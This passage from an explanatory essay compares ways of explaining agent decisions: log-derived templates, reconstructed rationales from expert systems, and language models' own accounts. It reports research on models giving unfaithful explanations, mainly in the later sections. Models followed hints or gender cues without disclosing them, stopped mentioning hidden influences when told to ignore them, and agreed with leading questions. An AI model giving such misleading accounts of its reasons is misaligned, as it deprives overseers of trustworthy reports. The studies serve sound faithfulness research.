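The prototype did not reach the domain level, so the approach has working software for engineers but not for the readers furthest from the code. The paper gives example mappings to that level but describes them as incomplete. One maps the refusal to the design events beneath it, but none covers the failed check against the daily limit, which explains the refusal. Under the support condition, the robot could not yet give its owner that reason. The missing mapping would not be hard to add, since the log contains the selected plan's condition, but someone would have to write it. The prototype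 also cannot explain why an agent did *not* do something, and Yan and colleagues had not tested it with users.

A short paper with the same title, by Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), still leaves the domain level for future work, but suggests that the framework could also cover agents built on language models. *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, also by Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), extends the framework beyond the single agent. It adds events from the environment, from the organisation that sets roles and rules, and from the interactions between them. In its example, software agents help a man named Giacomo build a house by auctioning the work to companies. One company finishes the floors on 25 February, five days after the deadline. The company achieves its goal but breaks its obligation, and explaining this requires events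 from both the agent and the organisation.

The held payment has the same structure, since an explanation based only on the agent's own events would leave out the controller's reason for the hold. The extension is also difficult in practice because logs from different machines have to agree on the order of events. The domain level and the implementation were still in progress.

One possible rule in this paper is to explain each event by an earlier event from the same component. In the example, creating a work plan explains adding a role, apparently because it came first. Both events are real and in the log, so the support condition is satisfied, but the link between them could be invented. An explanation relation needs a better basis than order in time.

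### A formal definition of "why"

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX* (2026), argue that earlier work on explaining agents to different audiences, including the multi-level framework, lacks a formal semantics, meaning an exact definition of what counts as an explanation. Theirs starts from a time-stamped trace of an agent's actions, beliefs and plans. If someone asks why the agent did x at time t, the answer is a set of factors, each with its own time. Roughly, the main rules are:

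- If x was part of a plan that the agent adopted for goal G, wanting G is a factor.
- If the agent chose that plan when its condition C held, believing C is a factor.
- If the agent passed over another plan for the same goal because its condition did not hold, that is a factor.
- If the agent could have used either of two plans and preferred one, the preference is a factor.

The recorded times matter when an agent repeats an action. A cleaning robot may pick up garbage 20 times, and the explanation of the first pickup should not include the reason for the third.

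If the trace does not show the agent doing x at time t, the explanation is an empty set. If the trace lacks information about an action's preconditions or effects, the rules may produce fewer factors but, according to Winikoff and colleagues, never false ones. The rule against invented reasons requires this property. Any program that turns the result into prose should still distinguish "the agent did not do this" from "the trace contains no reason".

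The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that each action can be matched to a single plan. In the case study, the researchers translated the trace by hand into the form the explainer needs. The explainer then gave eight factors for picking up one piece of garbage, including the belief that there had been no garbage at the previous step. An engineer might want all eight, but few other readers would.

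A fixed rule can shorten the list too. When someone asks why the agent did x rather than y, the explainer can drop the factors that would have supported y equally well. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that these explanations were significantly shorter than full ones.

Other designers have focused on the quality of the trace. In *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024) propose that every decision an agent makes should produce one event recording the decision's trigger, the information the agent looked up and the actions it took. The decision may depend only on the trigger and that information, so an auditor can replay it like a rule-based controller's decision. Explanations come from database queries over the stored events. Rodriguez and colleagues had not yet turned the query results into fluent prose.

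### Starting from the sentence

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) starts with the sentence a reader should receive and works back to the data it needs, whereas Yan and colleagues start with a log and build up from it. A domain expert, such as a lawyer, lists the explanations the organisation owes people, along with the minimum content of each and a sample text. Engineers then build four things.

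**Provenance patterns** set out what the system must record about each decision. They follow a web standard for describing data, activities and the people or organisations responsible. A pattern has blanks for details such as which electoral record came from which data provider. The application logs these details, and a separate explanation service fills in the blanks when someone asks for an explanation.

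Queries find the relevant parts of the record. One query follows the links from a credit decision back to every credit record that contributed to it.

Sentence plans are grammatical structures with slots for the results. One plan produces sentences of the form "Your credit score was impacted by …" and fills the slot with, for example, a salary and a late payment. It also adds each record's identifier, which it can turn into a link.

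A dictionary of reader profiles adjusts the wording for each reader. An applicant reads "your credit score", while bank staff read "the borrower's credit score".

Huynh and colleagues applied the method to two cases they developed with a credit rating agency and a local education authority. In the first, a bank rejects a credit card application. In the second, a child doesn't get a place at the parents' first choice of school.

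| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance patterns | 11 | 7 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Reader profiles | 2 | 2 |
| Person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The school case took 2 hours per sentence (3.2 working days of 7.5 hours each, divided by 12 sentences). The credit card case took longer partly because the engineers were still building the explanation service. For the school case they reused it and adapted the reader profiles mainly by replacing "borrower" with "guardian" and "the bank" with "the school".

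Huynh and colleagues regard two hours per sentence as an upper bound because they had no graphical tools, but that seems optimistic. They estimated the time from the dates of the first and last code changes and the share of their time that the engineers spent on the project. The engineers were three of the paper's authors, and the decision systems were simulations. The figure also leaves out the expert's work on the requirements and the work of connecting the service to a real system. Still, it gives a rough idea of scale. A controller with 40 rules and one sentence per rule for each of three readers would need 120 sentences. At this rate, writing them would take 240 hours, or a little over six weeks of work for one person.

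Filling every slot from the record also exposes missing data during development. The project's engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because a sentence needed data that the query did not return or that the provenance record had never captured. A person or a language model writing freely could cover the same gap with a plausible phrase, and nobody might notice until a customer complained.

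Huynh and colleagues considered generative AI but rejected it because it can produce false or biased statements. Many of their explanations meet legal duties, so they must be precise and must not mislead. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, and how well they now keep to a record is an empirical question. A sentence plan still has the advantage that a lawyer can approve its wording before any customer sees it.

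The reader profiles only change how a sentence addresses its reader. An auditor who needs the rule version and the time of each input requires different sentences, with their own plans and queries. To serve the four readers of the held payment, a company would have to combine the dictionary with something like Yan and colleagues' levels.

### Where derivation stops

Someone has to write the templates, mappings and queries in advance. If a company introduces a new rule, PAY-12, and nobody writes a sentence for it, the system can report only that "the controller held the payment under PAY-12" and show the fields, which is unhelpful but accurate. The work is manageable for a controller with a few dozen stable rules. But if the rules change every week, or readers ask questions nobody expected, the templates will always be incomplete.

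The agent itself is a harder case. Jason agents have named goals and plans that the rules can refer to, but an agent built on a language model leaves mostly tool calls and messages. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) points out that neither conveys what the agent was doing in terms a stakeholder would recognise. A log may show that an agent sent an email, but not whether the user had approved it or the agent had guessed that the user would want it. The paper proposes building such concepts into the agent's design, for example by allowing a research agent to commit a code change only if it links the change to a hypothesis formed in advance. The log would then contain a domain event that a summary could use.

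Fixed rules work on the lower levels of such an agent's activity. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the requests that an agent and its subprocesses make to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting a host, and turns them into a graph. The same log always gives the same graph, and no language model is needed to interpret the log. Results become less stable as the descriptions become more meaningful. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the same evidence can lead to different labels and different reconstructions of an agent's reasoning. It also finds that methods stay closer to the evidence when they keep to relations already in the log than when they infer new ones. For the held payment, a company can therefore derive the reason for the controller's hold but not the agent's reason for proposing the payment.

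A derived text also contains only what the record and the templates supply, and a lay reader may need background that neither includes.

Finally, a mistake in the record or the rules reaches every version. The beer robot's program has such a mistake: it counts the beers already delivered that day and refuses if the count is *greater than* 10. When the owner asks for an eleventh beer, the count is exactly 10, so the robot delivers it. It refuses the twelfth request, with a message that the Department of Health does not allow more than 10 beers a day. The sample accounts at all three levels are consistent with that message, and none gives the number of beers delivered. If the record had stored the tested value, as F5 does for the missing confirmation, an auditor would have seen the number 11 next to a limit of 10.

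Consistent versions can make such a mistake harder to notice. If an executive, an operator and an auditor find that their explanations match, they may take this as confirmation, although all three come from the same record. To find the error, someone has to compare the record with evidence from elsewhere, such as the number of bottles left in the fridge.

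## The case for reconstructing an explanation to suit the reader

An executive who reads that the controller held a payment under PAY-7 may still ask what counts as independent confirmation, why the company requires it, and why last month's payment to the same supplier went through. The decision record contains none of these answers, and Yan and colleagues' prototype did not reach the domain level, where such answers would belong. Supporters of reconstruction doubt that better templates will supply them. They think a good explanation for a non-specialist starts from what that person knows and wants to know, brings in knowledge from outside the record, and may depart from the steps the system took.

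The argument goes back to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

### Reading the rules back

MYCIN, an early expert system, advised doctors on treating infections. When it asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to learn the purpose of the question, or HOW to learn where an earlier conclusion came from. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three facts already established about the organism, and prints rule 37 in English: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.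 The doctor can then ask HOW MYCIN established each of the three facts. For one fact it cites another rule, and for another it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN derived these answers from a record it built during each session, a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it tried for each goal, and why any rule failed. The rules were built from a set of 60 basic components, each with its own English template, so a new rule made from the same components needed no new text.

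But these answers don't explain why the rule holds. A doctor might reasonably ask why an infection caught outside hospital points to that family of bacteria, but asking WHY again only brings up the next goal, which is to identify the organism. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that the program's links between findings and diagnoses condense underlying models of disease. Only those models can justify the links, and the rules did not contain them.

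### The knowledge left out of the program

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares a program that can't justify its steps to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In spring 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which a translation of its code could tell them. Others asked why a recommendation made sense, such as temporarily cutting the dose for a patient about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. One asked whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal. The trials were informal, but they show how quickly readers ask questions that a log of the program's steps can't answer.

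Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the advisory program and keep its reasons for each part. XPLAIN, as the system is called, combines a model of causes and effects in the body with general principles of treatment. One principle applies to any finding that fits this pattern:

finding → dangerous change in the heart ← too much of the drug

The program should reduce the dose of digitalis if a patient has a finding that raises the same risk as excess digitalis. XPLAIN searches its causal model and finds that low potassium qualifies, because low potassium and excess digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. It then writes code to check potassium and stores the match. If a doctor later asks why the program requests a potassium level, XPLAIN can explain the whole chain from potassium to the smaller dose.

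A log of the session would not contain that chain, but the chain is not invented, because XPLAIN used it to write the code. XPLAIN also separately explains what happened with a particular patient. In one example, a calcium level of 13 exceeds the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. A doctor can therefore tell the medical principle from the facts of the case.

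Looking for justifications also exposed a mistake in the original program, which treated myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the pattern, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that it instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys. Someone justifying the old program from its log alone would probably have written that myxedema increases sensitivity, which is plausible and matches the program's own label but is medically wrong.

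### A line of explanation separate from the line of reasoning

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that explanations based on a trace suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the system's reasoning substantially and add other knowledge of the subject.

*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a separate process builds by "reconstructing plausible connections" between parts of that reasoning. Human experts seem to do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge, and Wick suggests that this freedom may be one reason their explanations are good. If a system's method is too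 complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute a simpler one.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built a tool that works entirely this way. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe and never looks at how the planning program arrived at them. Its knowledge base comes from written documents, solved cases and human experts. When a user asks why a plan sets a particular cutting speed, RIETO looks for a rule or recommendation that

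- concerns cutting speed,
- applies to this workpiece,
- agrees with the plan, and
- fits the case more closely than the alternatives.

The user can then ask for the source of the rule, which may be a textbook. If the applicable rules all point to a different speed, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the plan's figure and lists the rules. This is an advantage over derivation, because an explainer with independent knowledge has some chance of catching the program's errors. The beer robot's three accounts agreed with one another but repeated the program's error.

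Kühn and Birk ask whether their approach deceives the user, and their answer depends on who the user is. A developer checking that the program works correctly needs the actual trace. Someone cutting the metal wants to know whether the plan is good, and sound arguments from a textbook are more useful for that than a list of search steps. This is convincing for lathes, because a cutting speed is right or wrong for cast iron regardless of how the program chose it.

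When a payment is held, readers want to know what the controller did. Suppose the company's treasury manual recommends delaying payments above $40,000 until the weekly cash review. That recommendation applies to the $48,200 payment and agrees with the outcome, so a tool like RIETO could give cash flow as the reason for the hold and cite a genuine source, even though the controller never consulted the manual. The recommendation is a decent argument for holding the payment, but the tool would have invented the claim that the controller held it for that reason.

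### Explaining as people do

Research on how people explain things to each other also supports fitting explanations to readers. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research for computer scientists and highlighted three properties:

- Explanations are **contrastive**. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without mentioning the alternative.
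- They are **selected**. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event.
- They are **social**. An explainer decides what to include by considering what the listener already believes.

"Why did the controller hold the payment?" may therefore be several questions. If the executive is asking why the controller didn't pay it, the reason is that there was no confirmation on file. If the executive is asking why the controller didn't refuse it, the reason is that PAY-7 leads to a hold when its condition is not met. To explain why this payment stopped when last month's went through, the writer needs last month's record too.

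Contrasts can make the writer's job easier. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and co-authors point out that someone explaining the difference between two cases does not need to know every cause of either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts that explanations are always contrastive and thinks traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. But a company can find out which alternative its executive has in mind without settling this question.

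*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method called model reconciliation, which fits an explanation to what the user believes about the system and includes only the relevant details. An executive who thinks the controller checks only payments above $50,000 mainly needs to hear that PAY-7 exists, while an operator who already knows PAY-7 well needs to hear only that the confirmation was missing.

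Miller's findings are a good reason to select and arrange facts differently for each reader, but they don't require anyone to supply a reason the system did not have. Miller also says people are biased in how they select facts for an explanation, so human habits are a poor guide to what an auditor should receive.

Rationale generation allows an explanation to differ from the actual cause. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea of explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". Ehsan and colleagues developed it in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) using Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river. People thought aloud while they played, software transcribed their speech, and the players could correct the text. The researchers trained a neural network on these comments to produce a plausible reason for any move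 an agent makes. They state that a rationale does not necessarily reveal how the agent decided.

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) revisits an evaluation in which 53 participants watched videos of three agents that explained themselves in different styles. The participants' confidence depended partly on whether the rationales were understandable and sounded human, and a rationale can be both without being true. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) summarises the defence of such rationales, which is that people also communicate well by giving reasonable motives that don't match what happened in their brains. The review also notes that users of the Frogger system could not question a rationale.

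The technique works with any type of agent, provided the network can read the agent's representation of the game and its move. This is convenient for developers, but the rationale leaves out how the agent chose its move. If two agents made the same move in the same position, one because it had learned to avoid cars and the other by chance, the network would have no basis for explaining the moves differently.

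### What a plausible reason proves

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers often give models credit for more than the evidence supports. Wang writes about language models that account for human decisions, such as choices between gambles, but the distinctions are useful for software too:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence that supports it |
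|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model gets the choice right | Accuracy on new cases |
| Rationale | The model gives a coherent, plausible account of the choice | Judgements by readers or experts |
| Explanation | The account tracks what produced the choice | Tests that a merely plausible account would fail |

A model can predict a choice correctly and explain it persuasively without identifying its cause. Wang argues that before crediting a model with an explanation, researchers should specify what the explanation is supposed to track, rule out systems that write reasons after seeing the outcome, choose evidence that suits the claim, and limit the conclusion to the setting they tested. For example, if a model attributes a gamble to fear of losses, they could present the choice in terms of gains and see whether the explanation still holds.

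The reason for holding the payment is unusually easy to test. An engineer can replay D-1047 with a confirmation on file and everything else unchanged. If PAY-7 no longer stops the payment, the missing confirmation made the difference. Adding a million dollars to the company's bank balance would change nothing, because neither rule checks the balance. A writer who had seen only the outcome could have made either the missing confirmation or a low balance sound like a convincing reason. The agent's decision to propose the payment is much harder to test, because it did not come from a written rule.

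Defenders of rationales can point out that human accounts are unreliable too. Wang agrees, citing research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. Psychologists therefore treat what people say as evidence that needs checking, so the comparison gives no reason to trust a model's account unchecked.

Another defence is that an explanation is good if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang does not object to this for text meant for users, as long as nobody presents it as a finding about causes. For decisions like the held payment, though, an explanation's usefulness often depends on getting the cause right. A supplier who is told that the hold was about cash flow may offer easier payment terms, but the payment will stay on hold until someone confirms the bank account.

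A better reply from supporters of reconstruction is that a bare trace can mislead a lay reader too. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows the original digitalis program's log of a check for myxedema. The program added the disease to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the disease to a third list. The three list changes are bookkeeping, and Swartout thinks they are more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The log contains no plain statement that the program is going to reduce the dose.

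The raw record of the held payment could mislead readers in similar ways. An executive who read PAY-9 and the agent's remark about fraud could wrongly conclude that the amount mattered and that the supplier was under suspicion.

This reply shows that explanations need selection and background, but not that they need made-up reasons. XPLAIN improved on the old log by adding medical background and leaving out bookkeeping. To filter the steps, it marked them with "viewpoints", so that a programmer could see details that a doctor would not. Swartout left open how to decide which viewpoint a particular user needs.

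### Which additions are safe

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the kinds of material that a writer might add to a record:

| Addition | Example for the held payment | Necessary source | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Held" means that the payment is waiting, not that the controller has refused it | The company's own definitions | Yes |
| Text and purpose of a rule | PAY-7 guards against impostors who announce false bank details | The policy archive, for the version in force | Yes, as a statement about the rule |
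| General background | The FBI recommends verifying such changes through a second channel | A named outside source | Yes, apart from the reasons |
| Contrast with an alternative | With a confirmation on file, PAY-7 would not have held the payment | The rule's text, a dated replay or a second record | Yes, after a check |
| Motive | The controller was worried about fraud | None | No |

**Definitions** carry the least risk, but they have to match how the system uses the term. An ordinary dictionary would not have settled the question about "stable" kidney function, for example. If PAY-7 accepts only a phone call to a known number as "independent confirmation", a writer who defines the phrase as "a second email from the supplier" has changed the rule.

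An explanation should attribute a rule's purpose to the people who wrote the rule, not to the controller that applied it. Policy documents can support the claim that the company adopted PAY-7 to stop impostors, but the record contradicts the claim that the controller held this payment because it suspected an impostor. If nobody wrote down the purpose, the explanation should leave it out, even if it seems obvious. Written purposes also go out of date, so a note written for version 2 of PAY-7 may be wrong about version 3. Swartout (1981) warned that when programmers keep explanatory text separate from code, they can change one without the other.

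General background can be true and relevant but still mislead because of where it appears. If a sentence about invoice fraud follows the supplier's name, many readers will connect the two. The background therefore needs its own label and, in this case, a reminder that the hold proves nothing about the supplier.

Contrasts are safe if someone has tested them or if they follow directly from the text of the rule. They should claim only what the test covered. For example, a replay of the 12 November decision does not guarantee what will happen on the next attempt.

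Attributing a motive to the controller breaks the rule against invented reasons, even if the writer labels the motive as a guess. "The controller was probably worried about fraud" gives the reader a reason that the record does not support, since the controller only tested a condition. A writer can still quote the agent's stated rationale as the agent's own words. If an engineer wants to guess why the agent proposed the payment, the guess belongs in the notes of an investigation, as a hypothesis to test.

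Wick's idea of substituting a simpler method needs the same care. Swartout considered a similar idea, which he called "white lies". The old digitalis program cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version used a sliding scale. Swartout suggested that XPLAIN could describe the old method first, as a teacher might, and then explain the difference. That is reasonable in a lesson about the program, but the old method would be a false explanation of a particular patient's dose. Similarly, "the controller holds payments when a supplier's bank details change" is simpler than PAY-7 but wrong. An operator who believed it would see no reason to get a confirmation.

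With these limits, the executive's summary of the held payment could keep its original wording and add a labelled paragraph:

> *This background is not from the decision record.* The company adopted PAY-7 because criminals sometimes write in a supplier's name and announce a new bank account (policy archive, PAY-7 version 3). The hold does not mean this supplier did anything wrong.

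## The case for the agent's own account, and how far it can be trusted

An executive can't learn from fixed templates or outside knowledge why the accounts agent proposed the payment, so the obvious thing to do is ask the agent.

The best argument for asking the agent to explain its decision is that its account may include information that nobody could recover from logs or any other source. An outside observer sees a model's inputs and outputs, but when the model writes an explanation, it may still have access to some of what happened in between.

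### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for this view. Its test assumes that someone who has learned how a model decides should be better at guessing what it will do in a similar case.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, and then a slightly different patient. It guesses how the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the new patient to the first model and check both guesses. They score the explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they deliver:

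gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, employee turnover and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Most of the pairs were real entries that differed in at most two features, so the models did not have to judge patients who could not exist. Five predictor models made the guesses.

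Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Larger models gave more useful explanations in one open family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models, so a company can't assume that a bigger model will give better explanations.

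### How much only the model knows

A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor. To test whether the model's own explanation helps more, Mayne and colleagues replaced it with one from a model of a different family, which had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's internals.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
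|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The advantage appears in every model family and is too consistent to be chance. It appears even in Gemma 3, the only family tested that does not reason in writing before it answers, so the models are not just rereading their written reasoning. But the advantage is small, because an outsider's explanation delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain. The explanations were useful mostly because they gave a competent account of why someone might give that answer, and supporters of reconstruction would say that they can supply that too.

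Some explanations also misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. That explanation implied it would also drive straight on if the sexes were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved and killed the men again.

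Some of the failures are due to the model's inconsistency rather than its explanations, since a model that answers the same question differently on different days can't be predicted perfectly. Always predicting one Qwen model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

An explanation can also help people predict a model's output without identifying what caused it. Suppose a model's explanation is that an employee will quit because of a low salary, when its answer actually depended on the junior job title. Someone who believed the explanation would still predict correctly whenever salary and title changed together. The tests covered choices between two answers, with no obvious incentive for concealment. An agent that has worked for three hours and could have taken any of 40 actions is a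 harder case, and Mayne and colleagues leave free-form text as an open problem.

### Three reasons for doubt

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider models' explanations of themselves highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They give three reasons.

One view is that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, as text, with no separate access to how it reached the answer. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured, because a model without such access should not explain its own workings better than a stronger outsider does. But an advantage of two to four points suggests far less access than people imagine when they ask an agent why it did something.

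Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which models became more or less accurate when they had to explain themselves. If a company asks for the reason before the agent acts, the request itself influences the action. If it asks afterwards, the agent may simply justify what it has already done. Asking before every action is probably better for anyone who wants to study the agent later, because at least the agent they study is then the same as the agent at work. A company that asks only when something has gone wrong gets an account written after the fact by a model that has received a different prompt.

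The last reason is that models make things up, have biases and tend to agree with the person they are talking to. An auditor who asks "Did you propose this because the invoice was overdue?" may get a yes only because the question suggested it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues still recommend reading these explanations, but as arguments to weigh, which may bring out an assumption or an alternative the reader had missed. They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the value of the agent's account still depends on finding out how often it is right.

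### Changing one factor

The most direct test of an agent's explanation is to change something in the input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, and the explanation doesn't mention that factor, the explanation has left out a cause.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) traces such tests back to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues found that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without being mentioned in their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues still found that leading reasoning models often followed hints in a question without acknowledging them.

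An example that Luo and colleagues take from Matton and colleagues (2025) shows how the test works. Researchers asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, the model cited skills and age but never gave gender as a reason.

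The test compares two quantities for each factor c:

- the causal effect, which is how far the distribution of answers moves when someone changes c
- the explanation-implied effect, which is how often the explanations credit c.

Luo and colleagues measure a factor's causal effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. For gender in the nursing question, that is ½ × (|0.26 − 0.70| + |0.74 − 0.30|) = 0.44, while the effect implied by the explanation is 0. If the explanations are faithful, the two effects should have a correlation close to 1 across many factors.

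An explanation is *incomplete* if it omits a factor that affected the answer, and *unsound* if it credits a factor that did not. The nursing explanations are incomplete. "The agent proposed the deletion because disk space was low" would be unsound if disk space had made no difference.

Luo and colleagues ran the test on two recent small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, adding hints to 2,000 multiple-choice questions. For example, one question asks whether "Zack Greinke struck out" is a plausible sentence, and the hint is the user's stated preference for the answer "implausible". When a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, the hint was given as a reason in at most 23% of Qwen's explanations and at most 12% of Gemma's.

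When the models were also told to ignore the user's opinion and decide on the evidence, some answers still followed the hint, but now the explanations almost never disclosed this (at most 2% for Qwen and none for Gemma). A company that writes "do not let the customer's tone affect your decision" into its agent's prompt might likewise get an agent that is still affected by tone but no longer mentions it.

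On a subset of about 100 questions per model, all chosen because the hint had worked, the correlation between actual causes and the causes the model credited was only 0.27 for Qwen and 0.34 for Gemma. The gain in prediction was negative for both, although Qwen's uncertainty range includes zero. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, who measured the average over ordinary cases, because Luo and colleagues selected cases where they knew a hidden influence was at work. An agent's account can therefore be informative in most cases but wrong in the one that leads to an inquiry.

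### Changing the decision to match the explanation

Luo and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call a removal wrapper. It works in four steps:

1. A helper model lists the factors in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains, and the helper marks which factors the explanation credits.
3. The helper deletes every factor that the explanation did not credit.
4. The main model answers the shortened question from scratch, and this becomes the final answer.

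The model no longer sees hints that its explanation never mentioned, so they can't influence the final answer. On the hint questions, the correlation rose to 0.87 for Qwen and 0.92 for Gemma. The results were more modest on a sample of 100 questions designed to provoke social bias. The number of hidden influences fell from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B but did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model credited different factors each time it answered, so the helper deleted different things.

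The method changes the decision to fit the explanation. This makes sense if the factors a model fails to mention are ones it should have ignored, such as the sex of a nurse. In other settings it could be dangerous. Suppose an accounts agent explains a proposed payment by its amount and due date, and doesn't mention that the supplier's bank details have changed. The wrapper would delete that change from the input and ask again. The new explanation might be complete, but the agent would no longer see the most important fact in the file. Luo and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't address unsound explanations, which cite factors that had no effect on the decision.

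### Keeping or removing the cited evidence

Two related tests use the evidence that an explanation cites. An engineer can rerun the decision with only that evidence, and if the answer stays the same, the evidence was sufficient. The engineer can also rerun it with only that evidence removed, and if the answer changes, the decision depended on it.

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to a task that is closer to an agent's real work than a quiz is. Power grids use a protocol called Modbus to carry measurements and commands between machines. The researchers turned each message into a short string of six fields, such as its direction, its function code and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o, an older model, labelled each string as normal or critical with about 98% accuracy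 on two public datasets.

A second call to the same model then wrote the explanation. It received the string and the label, and it could not change the label. It had to copy word for word the fields that supported the label, tag the type of risk, and suggest one edit that would reverse the label.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The cited fields appear word for word in the input | 100% |
| The label survives when only the cited fields remain | 95.64% |
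| The label changes when someone removes the cited fields | 73.15% |
| The same, for messages labelled critical | 95.27% |
| The same, for messages labelled normal | 44.19% |
| The label changes after the suggested edit | 23.43% |

Every citation was accurate, but in more than a quarter of cases the decision stayed the same without the evidence its explanation cited. A check that only compares an explanation with the record would have passed all of these explanations.

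The difference between the two labels makes sense, because a strange function code is a good reason to call a message critical, and little suspicion remains without it. A message is normal because nothing is wrong with it, so no single field explains the label and removing a few matters less. A decision to let something through may therefore be harder to explain than a decision to raise an alarm. The 95.64% is also less impressive than it looks, since three cited fields make up half of the input.

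For an operator, the most useful part of the agent's account may be what would have changed the decision, but the model was right about this less than a quarter of the time. If an agent writes "I would have approved this if the order had been under $5,000", anyone who plans to rely on that claim should first rerun the case with the order under $5,000.

These tests also have weaknesses. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to identical inputs, and that removing a comma can sometimes change the output, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the missing evidence mattered. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the evidence was irrelevant, either. Models have still predicted the mood of a text after researchers deleted every word that expressed it, presumably by relying on general knowledge. Incomplete text may also make a model behave in ways it never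 would with complete text.

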